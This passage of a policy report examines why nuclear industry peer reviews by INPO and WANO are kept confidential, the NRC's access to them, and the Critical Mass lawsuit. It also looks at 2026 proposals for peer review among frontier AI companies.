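# Confidential industry peer review and public accountability, from nuclear power to AI

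## Why nuclear operators keep peer reviews confidential, and who objects

In nuclear power, peer review means that experts, mostly from other operators, examine how safely an operator runs its plant. Two industry bodies, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide, organise most of these reviews and keep their reports confidential. Operators justify this with the candor argument that people tell reviewers more when they know the findings will not be published.

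Critics object that a safety judgment gives people outside the industry no assurance if they cannot read it. Aviation, banking and medicine also have to choose between confidentiality and disclosure, and they have done so in different ways. In 2026, several people proposed a similar arrangement to the nuclear one for the companies that train the most capable AI models. An important question is whether partial disclosure, such as releasing a summary or the conclusions of a review and withholding the rest, can keep reviewed firms candid while giving outsiders something to check.

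### What a review consists of

US utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission had just told them to police their own standards as well as obey a stricter regulator. INPO is a private non-profit without legal powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses and inspects the plants, holds those powers. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company with legal authority to build or operate a commercial reactor in the country has belonged from the start, and chief executives of member utilities held 12 of the 14 board seats.

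INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the process in 2011, when it studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that a team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and were not allowed to come from the utility under review, though INPO's own account lists some evaluators from the host utility. An evaluation took five to six weeks, with two spent on data the site had sent ahead, two at the plant, one on writing, and perhaps another reviewing the results with INPO's president. The process has since changed. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a full team spending one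 week on site and one back in Atlanta, after which a smaller group returns to validate the findings.

Reviewers look at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, as well as matters that affect several departments, such as safety culture. They watch operators during simulator exercises and, when the timing allows, during a refuelling or startup. They compare the plant with performance objectives that INPO writes with the industry. These objectives are often stricter than federal rules, so a plant can receive a finding without having broken any law.

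The utility gets a written report of its strengths and areas for improvement, along with its replies and the corrective steps it commits to. It also gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced). The review team tells the chief executive the grade privately at the closing meeting, often adding more intuitive remarks about problems that may be developing.

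INPO and its members may not share the reports with anyone outside the member utility, with some exceptions. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer, may read them at INPO's office, and INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site. Members also keep INPO documents out of litigation.

Plants have far less privacy within the industry. INPO posts useful lessons on a closed website without naming the plant involved. The oil spill commission found that INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room once a year and revealed every plant's grade. About 40% of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. This made the executives accountable to one another, but people who live beside a plant cannot learn its grade from INPO.

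WANO started its peer reviews in 1991 as a voluntary pilot modelled on INPO's. Hosting them is now an obligation of membership, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO has moved towards a review every four years, with a follow-up after two. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes a team from several countries that treats the station manager as its customer and tests each observation by asking "so what?" The plant receives a report and a confidential numerical rating (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Others receive much less. For reactors about to start up, WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) promises the host's chief executive an independent and accurate picture of readiness, while other WANO members and the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency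 (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, get generic information about areas for improvement.

### The candor argument

The case for secrecy starts from how little a visiting team can learn on its own. About twenty people spend a couple of weeks at a site that its staff have run for years. Procedures and records show them how the organisation ought to work. But every plant also relies on unwritten practices, as Wahlström and his co-authors (three safety researchers) point out, and these can drift into hazardous habits that the written rules forbid. Reviewers often learn of such habits only because someone mentions them.

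Plant staff take a risk when they tell reviewers about a problem. A technician may get a colleague into trouble, a manager may be giving evidence to a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, and the local paper may report on the company. Publishing the reviews increases these risks, so people say less. Reviewers also write less bluntly when they know that strangers will read their reports, which leaves the plant with a weaker list of things to repair. On this view, the public benefits from confidential reports because they make nearby plants safer.

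The evidence that confidentiality makes reviews franker is thin. Wahlström and colleagues compare WANO's reviews with those of the IAEA, whose results have often become public, and judge that publication tends to produce "a quite diplomatic report". But they worked from WANO's documents and meetings with its staff, and did not count the findings in confidential and published reviews. Some of what they report weakens the case for confidentiality. WANO's team leaders are also expected to polish blunt statements, even though no outsider will read them. Many people at host plants see the confidential review as one more burden, and the same observations recur from one review to the next. In Canada, a review of all of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in the 1990s led the company to shut several of them for long periods, and its full text was put on the web. Publication does not seem to have made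 that review diplomatic, although it is unclear whether the staff who spoke to the reviewers knew that the text would be published.

Wahlström and colleagues accept that some summary information may have to be public, but say that open dialogue is far easier when the plant can count on confidentiality "at least in details".

### A worked example

How much publication a firm will tolerate depends on how likely the reviewer is to find the problem anyway. The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are made up.

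Suppose a firm knows of a flaw that would cost $c=1$ to repair. If the flaw becomes public, the firm loses $L=20$ in business, lawsuits and reputation. If the firm keeps quiet, the reviewer still finds the flaw with probability $q$, and the firm then pays an extra $F=12$ for concealing it. Anything the reviewer knows, whether from the firm or unaided, becomes public with probability $p$.

Telling the reviewer costs the firm $c+pL$. Keeping quiet costs nothing if the reviewer misses the flaw and $c+pL+F$ if the reviewer finds it, which averages out at $q(c+pL+F)$. So the firm discloses if

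$$c+pL \le q(c+pL+F), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \le \frac{1}{L}\left(\frac{qF}{1-q}-c\right).$$

The table applies this rule to 100 firms in the same position.

| Reviewer's chance of finding the flaw unaided ($q$) | Highest $p$ at which firms disclose | At that $p$: flaws repaired / made public | If everything is published ($p=1$): repaired / made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 100 / 15 | 25 / 25 |
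| 0.5 | 0.55 | 100 / 55 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.8 | 1 (any $p$ will do) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Confidentiality matters most when reviewers rely on the firm to tell them about its flaws. With these numbers, a reviewer whose chance of finding a flaw unaided, $q$, is above about 0.64 can publish everything without discouraging the firm from disclosing. Below that, the reviewer has to promise some confidentiality, and one who would find only one flaw in four has to promise to publish almost nothing. If $q$ is below 1/13, or roughly 0.08, the firm keeps quiet even when the reviewer never publishes anything.

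In the middle row, where the reviewer would find half the flaws unaided, a rule to publish 55% of what the reviewer knows leads to more repairs and tells the public about more flaws than a rule to publish all of it. In the top row, the public has to choose between more repairs and more information. Full publication tells it about 25 flaws instead of 15, but leaves 75 unrepaired that nobody outside the firms knows about.

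The example leaves out a lot. It treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the technician who knows about the flaw and the executive who would suffer from publicity are different people. A hidden flaw never causes an accident, though the risk of one would push the firm towards disclosure. The example holds $q$ fixed, although a reviewer with more time or better access finds more. The firm loses the same 20 whether it confesses or gets caught. Whole findings are published at random, while a real rule might release only a summary, from which the firm would lose much less than 20. Perhaps most important, the flaw is there from the start, so the example cannot show whether the prospect of publication would have led the firm to prevent it. Economists' formal models of disclosure, especially in banking, address some of these points.

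### Who objects, and what they want

People who live near a plant want reasons to trust it. For peer review to provide them, Wahlström and colleagues write, the public would need confidence in the reviewing organisation and some understanding of how a review works, how the team reports its results and how the plant responds. INPO partly meets these conditions by describing its procedure openly and publishing evidence of the industry's improvement. In its 2007 account, the typical US plant of the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year; by 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. But INPO compiled these figures itself, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, so it is unclear from these figures how much peer review contributed. They also cover the industry as a whole, while people who live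 beside a reactor want to know its own grade. The oil spill commission's percentages imply that seven to ten of the 66 US sites were graded 3 or 4. INPO's independence is also in doubt because its directors run the companies it reviews. Since the public can't see the reports, it can't check them for signs of leniency and allow for it.

Operators also have a reply to critics besides the candor argument. Wahlström and colleagues fear that once reviews are used to convince the public, their main purpose will become unclear, and plants or the reviewing bodies themselves will start competing in unsound ways.

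Governments at home want facts solid enough to justify an order, a fine or a shutdown, and to survive a challenge in court. A private grade that the regulator may read but not keep is poor evidence for that. This does limited damage in the nuclear case, because the NRC does its own inspections and INPO has undertaken to make sure that legally reportable defects reach the NRC. Private review becomes dangerous when a government substitutes it for its own. The oil spill commission cited a voluntary programme of 2004 in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their mortgage holdings. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. That leaves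 open who should read the reviews. If a regulator can punish a plant for what peers write down, the plant will treat the peers as inspectors. Wahlström and colleagues observe that regulators' own reviews are quite formal because regulators may intervene.

A rival state wants proof that does not depend on trusting the other side or anyone the other side has chosen. Reactor safety seldom requires such proof, because a country gains little by secretly running its own reactors badly, whereas it might gain a great deal by secretly pressing ahead with AI. After the alarming AI incidents of summer 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify that a slowdown was happening, and that some experts envisioned a deal similar to nuclear arms control. Publishing peer reviews would not help much, because the rival would still have to trust what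 the other country's companies wrote about one another. Inspectors who answer to the rival state could satisfy it without publishing anything.

### The nuclear model in the AI proposals of 2026

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 for copying INPO. He separates two jobs of regulation: learning about new risks, and imposing binding rules with penalties. He argues that INPO did the first job well because the industry supplied its best experts and had them inspect one another's plants. He expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend key employees or risk losing intellectual property, and proposes a separate body staffed by well-paid, concerned engineers, beginning with the big firms working in the United States. He also argues that the "embedded evaluators"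 whom Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic wants to place inside AI companies lack the independence they need. Victor writes that INPO helps policymakers and the public, as well as firms, learn how to avoid the worst risks. He does not mention that INPO's reports are confidential, which means the public has to learn from other sources.

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, is more worried about what private review can hide. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he proposes that AI companies evaluate one another's models before deployment, share safety information through secure channels, agree on red lines, and submit to independent auditors, with the state as a background enforcer. He grants that such schemes can turn into cartels or public relations, and argues that private coordination works only inside a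 wider system of "transparency, verification and public authority". He cites INPO as one precedent but does not discuss its secrecy or say who would publish what. Because he wants information shared through secure channels, much of it would probably stay closed, and he does not address the difficult question of how that fits with the transparency he asks for.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has made the most concrete suggestion. In an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, he proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks on safety and security and give competitors a week or two with each new model before its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that this goes far beyond current practice, because members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that xAI has not joined,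 share information about threats but do not show one another unreleased models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*, Musk wanted to include Chinese companies and have reviewers flag risks to the US and Chinese governments. CNA reported that, under his proposal, government would step in if a company failed to deal with a serious concern.

Musk returned to the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueban los modelos*, he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies each let the others run their own safety tests on its models, so that competitors would judge a model instead of the company that built it. Musk conceded that the method was imperfect and said that his rivals had not agreed to it.

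Tests of this kind would depend less on candor than an INPO visit does, since a rival with access to the model can look for dangerous behaviour without the company's help. In the worked example, $q$ would be higher for whatever shows up in a test. It would stay low for what happened during training and for incidents the company kept to itself, which it may be reluctant to share with a direct competitor. INPO's members undertake not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, but the press accounts of Musk's plan mention no such undertaking and no rule on publication. In the July version, the reviewers were to alert governments. Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* reports that in the September version they would raise the alarm if they saw cause for concern. Musk did not say whom they would alert.

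## INPO's plant evaluations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Under a series of written agreements between the NRC and INPO, NRC staff may read what INPO writes about an American nuclear plant, but the public may not. In June 1981 the two bodies signed an agreement on sharing operating data, which William Dircks, the NRC's senior staff official, sent to the commissioners in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship* (1981). They have revised the terms several times since. The revision reported in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (Andersen, 2010) only renamed an INPO product. In 2019 the NRC and INPO were still meeting under a version dated September 2013, according to a summary of that year's meeting on training by Cowdrey (2019), an NRC branch chief.

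### What the NRC may read, copy and act on

Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors and their managers read evaluation reports at the plant. NRC managers may also read the final reports at INPO's office in Atlanta. The same terms apply to WANO's reports on American plants. The NRC may send someone to observe an INPO evaluation if the plant agrees, but regional staff normally don't observe evaluations at plants in their own region.

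NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations, but in August 1990 the agency told them not to take possession of the reports, copy them for colleagues or use them as a basis for regulatory action, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. If a report raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, an inspector could, with a senior regional official's agreement, ask the utility what it had done about it. Possession matters because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and NRC staff told GAO that they would release INPO reports in their hands if the law required it. A campaign group had already sued for INPO documents that the NRC held.

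In the 2007 agreement, the NRC committed to pursuing correction of INPO's findings only for significant safety problems that it had no other reasonable way to deal with. It also said it would treat a violation that a utility discovers through an INPO evaluation as one the utility found itself. Regulators tend to go easier on such violations, so plants risk less by being open with INPO. The agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC can depart from it whenever it thinks its duties require that.

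INPO holds other information besides its evaluations, and some of it travels further. The table shows who could see what under the 2007 terms.

| Information | What the NRC could do with it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports on each plant | Read them at the plant or in Atlanta | Nothing |
| INPO's alerts to plants about events elsewhere | Keep copies on its internal network | Nothing from INPO, though the NRC publishes its own notices |
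| Performance indicators for each plant | Obtain them on request, and check them with the plant before using them in a decision about it | Nothing, unless the law compelled release |
| Radiation exposure at each plant, and indicators for the industry as a whole | Obtain and publish them | Whatever the NRC published |
| Monthly operating data, including the reason for each shutdown | Use them without restriction | Whatever the NRC published |
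| Reports on the accreditation of training | Read them at the plant or in Atlanta | The accreditation criteria, but not the reports |

INPO lets the NRC publish data on a plant's operation, such as when and why it shut down, but keeps its own judgment of how well the staff run the plant confidential. Someone living nearby could therefore learn about the shutdowns, but not whether INPO had foreseen the problems.

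The agreement between INPO and the NRC became slightly looser between 1988 and 2007. In the 1988 version, included in the NRC's file on a letter from Senator Alfonse D'Amato (1990), each side promised its best efforts and "a reasonable degree of care" in passing on significant safety information in good time. In 2007 they promised only best efforts. Apart from INPO's commitment on legally reportable defects, neither version requires INPO to hand over a finding simply because it is serious.

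### Evaluations that reached the public

Some early evaluations became public. In response to a freedom-of-information request about INPO's part in reporting information to the NRC, the agency enclosed one group of documents in full and released the factual portions of another. The package is now in an online archive, where the NRC (2020) lists 14 evaluations of 13 plants, dated from July 1981 to May 1983. They include evaluations of Hatch in Georgia (May 1983, 39 pages), Browns Ferry in Alabama (1982, 52 pages) and Fort St. Vrain in Colorado (December 1981, 35 pages). Apart from a one-page entry for Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the evaluations average about 42 pages.

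An evaluation report contains far more than the single-digit grade that INPO gives the chief executive. INPO officials told GAO that the reports concentrated on exceptions, where a plant fell short of INPO's performance objectives. The next evaluation team follows up on the utility's written responses. The package also contains a 103-page copy of the objectives and criteria, marked up with changes as of August 1982, so an outsider can look up the standard behind a criticism. It includes evaluations of Oconee in South Carolina from July 1981 and January 1983, so a reader can also look for recurring problems, which a grade or industry average would not allow.

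The reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire caused more trouble. Citizens' groups obtained them around the time the NRC gave the plant its full-power licence. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition that opposed a reactor in New York State, told D'Amato in April 1990 that the reports revealed many previously undocumented problems, which the NRC had not addressed when it licensed Seabrook. The coalition wrote that many of them affected crucial safety systems, and that the company had admitted it would deal with these only after full-power operation had begun. This is a campaign group's account, and it does not show that any of the problems broke a rule.

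The coalition also quoted an INPO memorandum defending secrecy, in which INPO feared that "public and/or political pressure" would push the NRC to follow up INPO's evaluations with regulatory action. Plant staff may well speak more freely if the NRC does not act on the findings, but the memorandum suggests that, apart from encouraging candor, INPO also wanted to spare the NRC from having to explain its inaction.

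Earlier in April 1990 a House subcommittee had written to the NRC, concerned that the agency had licensed Seabrook without reviewing certain INPO reports. The NRC replied that it didn't need to review every INPO document, because utilities have to report significant violations and safety deficiencies anyway. Even so, from August 1990 it required its resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plants, to read every INPO evaluation of their site, check whether the results were broadly consistent with the NRC's own, and make sure that the utility had reported any significant safety issue. Public access to the evaluations did not change, as the NRC's online archive entry for another 1990 reply confirms (NRC, 2020).

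Secrecy also affects the public hearings where people can contest a plant's licence. According to GAO, the licensing board generally considers only the issues that opponents raise, and an INPO finding would come before it only if it related to one of them. Opponents who have not seen the INPO report cannot know which of its findings to raise. The NRC's staff separately review all safety issues and publish their evaluation, so a finding could still get attention, but the staff would decide how much.

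### GAO and Public Citizen check the NRC

Two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO in May 1990 whether the NRC was treating INPO's work as a substitute for its own. GAO interviewed officials at both bodies and reviewed the INPO documents in the NRC's files, along with hearings, court cases and the agreements. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC staff said they would use INPO reports in "rare instances" but could not name one.

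This finding is weaker than it sounds. NRC staff are not allowed to copy INPO's reports or act on them, so the agency's files would contain little to show that they had relied on the reports, even if they had. GAO also does not describe comparing an INPO evaluation with the NRC's inspections of the same plant, which would have shown whether the NRC was missing problems.

GAO did find that INPO's work had replaced some of the NRC's. The NRC used to send special teams of six to ten experienced inspectors to examine how utilities managed their plants. It raised the number of these inspections from three in fiscal year 1979 to ten in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year from 1982, "in recognition that similar evaluations" were coming from INPO. The inspectors thought INPO's evaluations were similar to their own but more comprehensive. However, the special inspections were partly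 meant to judge how effective INPO was, so the NRC had reduced a check on INPO because of INPO's own work. The loss may not have been large, since one of these teams inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, and the plant still lost its feedwater system in the mid-1980s through a series of equipment failures and operator errors. The NRC then replaced the special inspections with detailed examinations of individual safety systems, including their hardware.

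GAO's main criticism concerned the notices the NRC sends to utilities when a fault at one plant might exist at others. The NRC publishes its notices, while INPO sends its own alerts only to the industry. In February 1990 NRC staff were drafting a notice about a type of pressure-relief valve whose nozzles three plants had set wrongly, which could have left a plant without a safety system. When INPO issued an alert on the same valves, the staff judged that it covered the matter and dropped the notice. The NRC dropped about 12 notices this way in two years, while issuing around 180. Every plant got the warnings, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the faults might be widespread. Much of the underlying information was available in the reports utilities must file about events at their plants, though a reader would have had to connect several of them. GAO also noted that the NRC sometimes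 left it to reactor manufacturers to warn the industry, but in those cases it published the manufacturer's report.

According to the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out, and later closed the recommendation as implemented. The 2007 agreement only partly follows that recommendation. It bars the NRC from dropping a notice solely because INPO has covered the issue, but lets the NRC take INPO's coverage into account.

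In the early 1990s the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's periodic assessments of the same plants, which GAO had not done. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group's Critical Mass Energy Project concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO had raised in all eight areas INPO evaluated. It also accused the NRC of shielding the industry's self-evaluations from public scrutiny.

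In 1990, in correspondence about how it handled the INPO reports on one plant, the NRC had already called INPO's evaluations and its own "generally compatible & complementary", according to an archive entry of the NRC (2020). Its staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew about any significant safety problem in them. The NRC had a duty to act on the gaps that Public Citizen found if some involved failing safety equipment, but not if they were mostly shortfalls from INPO's high standards. Readers can't tell which was the case from the fact that all eight areas had gaps. The NRC's assessments were also a poor basis for comparison. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, recalls that people saw them as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency, which is why the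 NRC replaced them in 2000.

GAO and Public Citizen could both have been right. If inspectors read INPO's reports but don't follow up on the findings, the NRC is not using INPO as a substitute, but it is also not addressing what INPO finds. The 1990 rules steered inspectors towards this practice.

INPO told GAO that publication would do harm even if staff kept talking freely. It said that a utility forced to defend itself in public would concentrate on meeting the legal requirements, where no one could fault it, and stop aiming for INPO's higher standard. INPO would also come to look like a regulator. This seems a reasonable worry about publishing every shortfall from excellence, but it is a weaker argument for withholding the fact that a plant has twice failed to fix the same problem.

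### Announcing a security failing without describing it

The NRC partially discloses failings in plant security, such as a gap that intruders could use. In April 2006 it decided to publish the cover letters of its security inspection reports (Smith 2006, *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*). In each letter the NRC summarises the inspection and indicates whether inspectors found any deficiencies. It does not describe the deficiencies, but confirms that the plant promptly corrected them or took other measures to compensate.

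Richard Meserve, who chaired the NRC at the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks, recommended this approach to Japan's nuclear regulator after security failures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Fuketa, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *NRA Comments for External Advisors' Advice/Comments*, reproduce his advice with their replies. Meserve wrote that the NRC typically announces that it found a failing and that the plant addressed it immediately, and also issues a general report each year. He accepted that this falls short of full transparency, but thought sensible people would understand why. He also expected a regulator's openness about safety to earn it some trust on security, where it has to withhold more.

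The argument about trust does not transfer easily to INPO. People who doubt an NRC security letter can read the NRC's safety inspection reports and judge whether the agency is generally frank about problems, and the NRC can order a plant to make repairs. INPO publishes no evaluations that would allow such a judgment, and it has no power to order anything. The reasons for secrecy also differ. The NRC can reveal that a security weakness existed without doing much damage, because an attacker needs the details. A utility worried about its reputation may object to any announcement. INPO also measures plants against excellence, so most evaluations probably find something to improve, and announcing that a plant had findings would tell its neighbours almost nothing.

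Even when the security rule works as intended, readers cannot tell a trivial lapse from a grave one. Toyoshi Fuketa, who chaired the Japanese regulator, replied to Meserve that the special treatment of security was a distant cause of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa failures, because it made some people less accountable and could hide the incompetence of self-described specialists. Another commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, wanted Japan to announce more of the security problems it found, and thought that brief notices would improve on its existing practice.

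Soon, an American notice that a plant has fixed a failing will often concern an exercise that the plant itself ran. The NRC tests security with mock attacks on plants. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to stop leading these exercises by 2028 and have the plants' operators run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The accompanying cut in security inspection resources is about 50%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

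### Fewer inspections, and new companies outside INPO

The NRC is also reducing its safety inspections. In February 2026 Michael King, its senior staff official, proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38%, from about 2,000 a year to roughly 1,250 at a typical site with two reactors. King noted that the yearly number of events that could have led to an accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and that emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the inspection programme's first five years. Every existing plant would keep at least two resident inspectors. The commissioners accepted the plan with changes, and the NRC announced an estimated 38% reduction.

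The results King cites are reasonable evidence that the plants have become safer, but weaker evidence that they will stay safe under lighter inspection, because the NRC was inspecting them at close to full strength throughout. An NRC staff member told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety findings (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). In the same article, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane pointed to Fukushima, where the operator's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems during years of collusion with the government.

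The public will also see less of what the NRC finds, because the commissioners raised the threshold for including an inspector's finding in a report. Weaver approved the change in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* and acknowledged that it would probably reduce the number of "Green" findings, those of very low safety significance, in publicly available reports. Plants still have to correct the violations. An NRC staff member formally dissented from the new threshold, and the NRC kept both the dissent and its response in a non-public enclosure.

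Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has defended reduced inspection by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. He told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If so, the public cannot read the results of the closest examination of American reactors, and the NRC is cutting back the inspections whose results it can read. INPO would also struggle to fill the gap for the NRC, because under the 1990 rules an inspector who learned of a problem from an INPO report normally had to establish it independently before acting, which takes inspection hours.

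The NRC relies on INPO most for training. Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now consults for the industry, told Camacho that the NRC has "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO for the training of operations and maintenance staff. The 2007 agreement describes the arrangement more cautiously. INPO manages the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, which the NRC accepts as one way, though not the only way, of meeting its training rule. The NRC itself examines new reactor operators before licensing them. It also nominates voting members to the accrediting board and sends staff to some of the board's meetings, though not its private deliberations, and on at least one accreditation visit a year. These arrangements let the NRC see whether INPO's process is working. Outsiders can read the accreditation criteria and the minutes of the two bodies' coordination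 meetings, and in 2019 the annual meeting on training, at INPO's headquarters, was open to the public.

All of this assumes that a plant's operator belongs to INPO. Every US utility with a nuclear plant does, but many of the companies now designing new reactors do not. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee commercial microreactors. Morris suspected that newcomers tend to regard INPO as more red tape because they have not seen what it does for reliability. INPO said it had confidentiality agreements with seven further companies and was in early talks with five. In July TerraPower, which is building a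 reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

A start-up that stays out of INPO avoids the yearly meeting at which chief executives hear one another's grades, and its rivals lose a way to spot a weak operator whose accident could damage them all. The public never had access to INPO's reports, but it loses the indirect protection of having other operators review the plant. The NRC may not make up for this, since it has yet to decide whether the new kinds of reactor need resident inspectors.

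The NRC's commissioners have told its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028, and then to review whether the agreement with INPO needs updating. In 1990, NRC inspectors already had to judge whether INPO's results for their plant were broadly consistent with the NRC's own. One modest change would be for the NRC to publish that judgment once per evaluation, without quoting INPO's report. If the results agreed, residents would have some reason to trust the NRC's public findings. Plants would probably resist, because a published disagreement would show residents and plaintiffs' lawyers that something in the closed report needed explaining.

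## Critical Mass v. NRC: the lawsuit over INPO's reports

American judges examined the candor argument in a lawsuit that began in 1984. Under an agreement of April 1982, INPO sent reports to the NRC on condition that the agency would not pass them on without INPO's consent. In January 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, the arm of Public Citizen that later compared INPO's reports with the NRC's assessments, asked the NRC for these reports. INPO withheld its consent, and the NRC refused.

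Critical Mass sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold records only if one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers commercial information that someone outside the government has supplied and that is "privileged or confidential". The Act doesn't define "confidential", and the judges disagreed for eight years about what the NRC had to prove for INPO's reports to qualify.

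### The documents at issue

Critical Mass wanted reports from an INPO programme that collects and analyses information about events at nuclear plants and sends the lessons to the industry. It was not asking for INPO's plant evaluations. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), one of three rulings in the case by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, lists three types of report. Significant event reports describe an event, its possible causes and effects, and INPO's analysis. Significant operating event reports follow up in more detail, with recommendations for plants in general. Operation and maintenance reminders cover smaller problems and how plants fixed them. To write all three, INPO's analysts ask working-level employees who know about the event for comments.

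The candor argument applies differently to these reports than to evaluations. Only the utility and a few others see an evaluation, but INPO sent the event reports to all its members, an insurer, an industry safety centre and, where relevant, equipment vendors and consultants. A technician who told INPO about a mistake could already expect his employer and people across the industry to read about it, so publication would have added only readers outside the industry.

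Much of the factual content of INPO's reports was also already public in the event reports that utilities must file with the NRC. INPO added an interpretation of what had gone wrong and why.

The NRC also kept copies of the event reports, so the Act applied to them, but it does not apply to evaluations that inspectors only read at the plant. None of the rulings decided whether the public could see an evaluation, or whether public access would make plant staff speak less freely to an evaluation team.

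### Two rulings for the NRC, and two reversals

The first judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, applied the test that the D.C. Circuit had set in 1974 in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*. Under this test, information was confidential if releasing it was likely either to impair the government's ability to get necessary information in future or to substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. The NRC did not claim competitive harm, so it had to show impairment.

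Critical Mass argued that the NRC could not lose any information by releasing INPO's reports. Utilities already had to give it the underlying data, and if INPO stopped sending reports, the NRC could subpoena them or require its licensees to hand them over. Judge Jackson replied that INPO held no licence, had no duty to report anything or even to write reports, and could disband whenever it liked. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1986), he said he preferred voluntary reports to ones the NRC had extracted "in circumstances less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness". He cited no testimony for this, and the only affidavit he mentioned, from INPO's communications director, was about who received the reports.

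Jackson also held that the safety reports were commercial information, even though a non-profit produced them, because details of how a plant was run could affect its owner's profits. This possible effect on profits gave utilities a reason to want secrecy even if publication would not have made their staff less frank.

In 1987 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit overturned the ruling in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice. INPO had said only that it would stop sending its reports to the NRC, not that it would stop writing them or sending them to its members, and the NRC conceded that it had ample legal power to get them from the utilities. The NRC therefore needed to show that the reports would become less valuable if it had to obtain them by other means. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions*, a digest of information cases,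 the court appeared to be setting a new, higher standard of proof for agencies.

The panel had identified a candor problem that the NRC's legal powers do not solve. The NRC can subpoena an existing report, but not a remark that a technician decided not to make to INPO's analysts.

The case went back to Jackson, and INPO joined it as a defendant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 1990 opinion, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, describes "a host of" sworn statements from senior people at INPO and the NRC. They said the reports were valuable for their insight into the root causes of events, which often involved human error. INPO's analysts tried to get plant staff to reflect critically on their own conduct and their colleagues', and the sworn statements predicted that staff would do this less if the reports were public.

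Critical Mass offered no evidence of its own, but it made three arguments from what the NRC had conceded:

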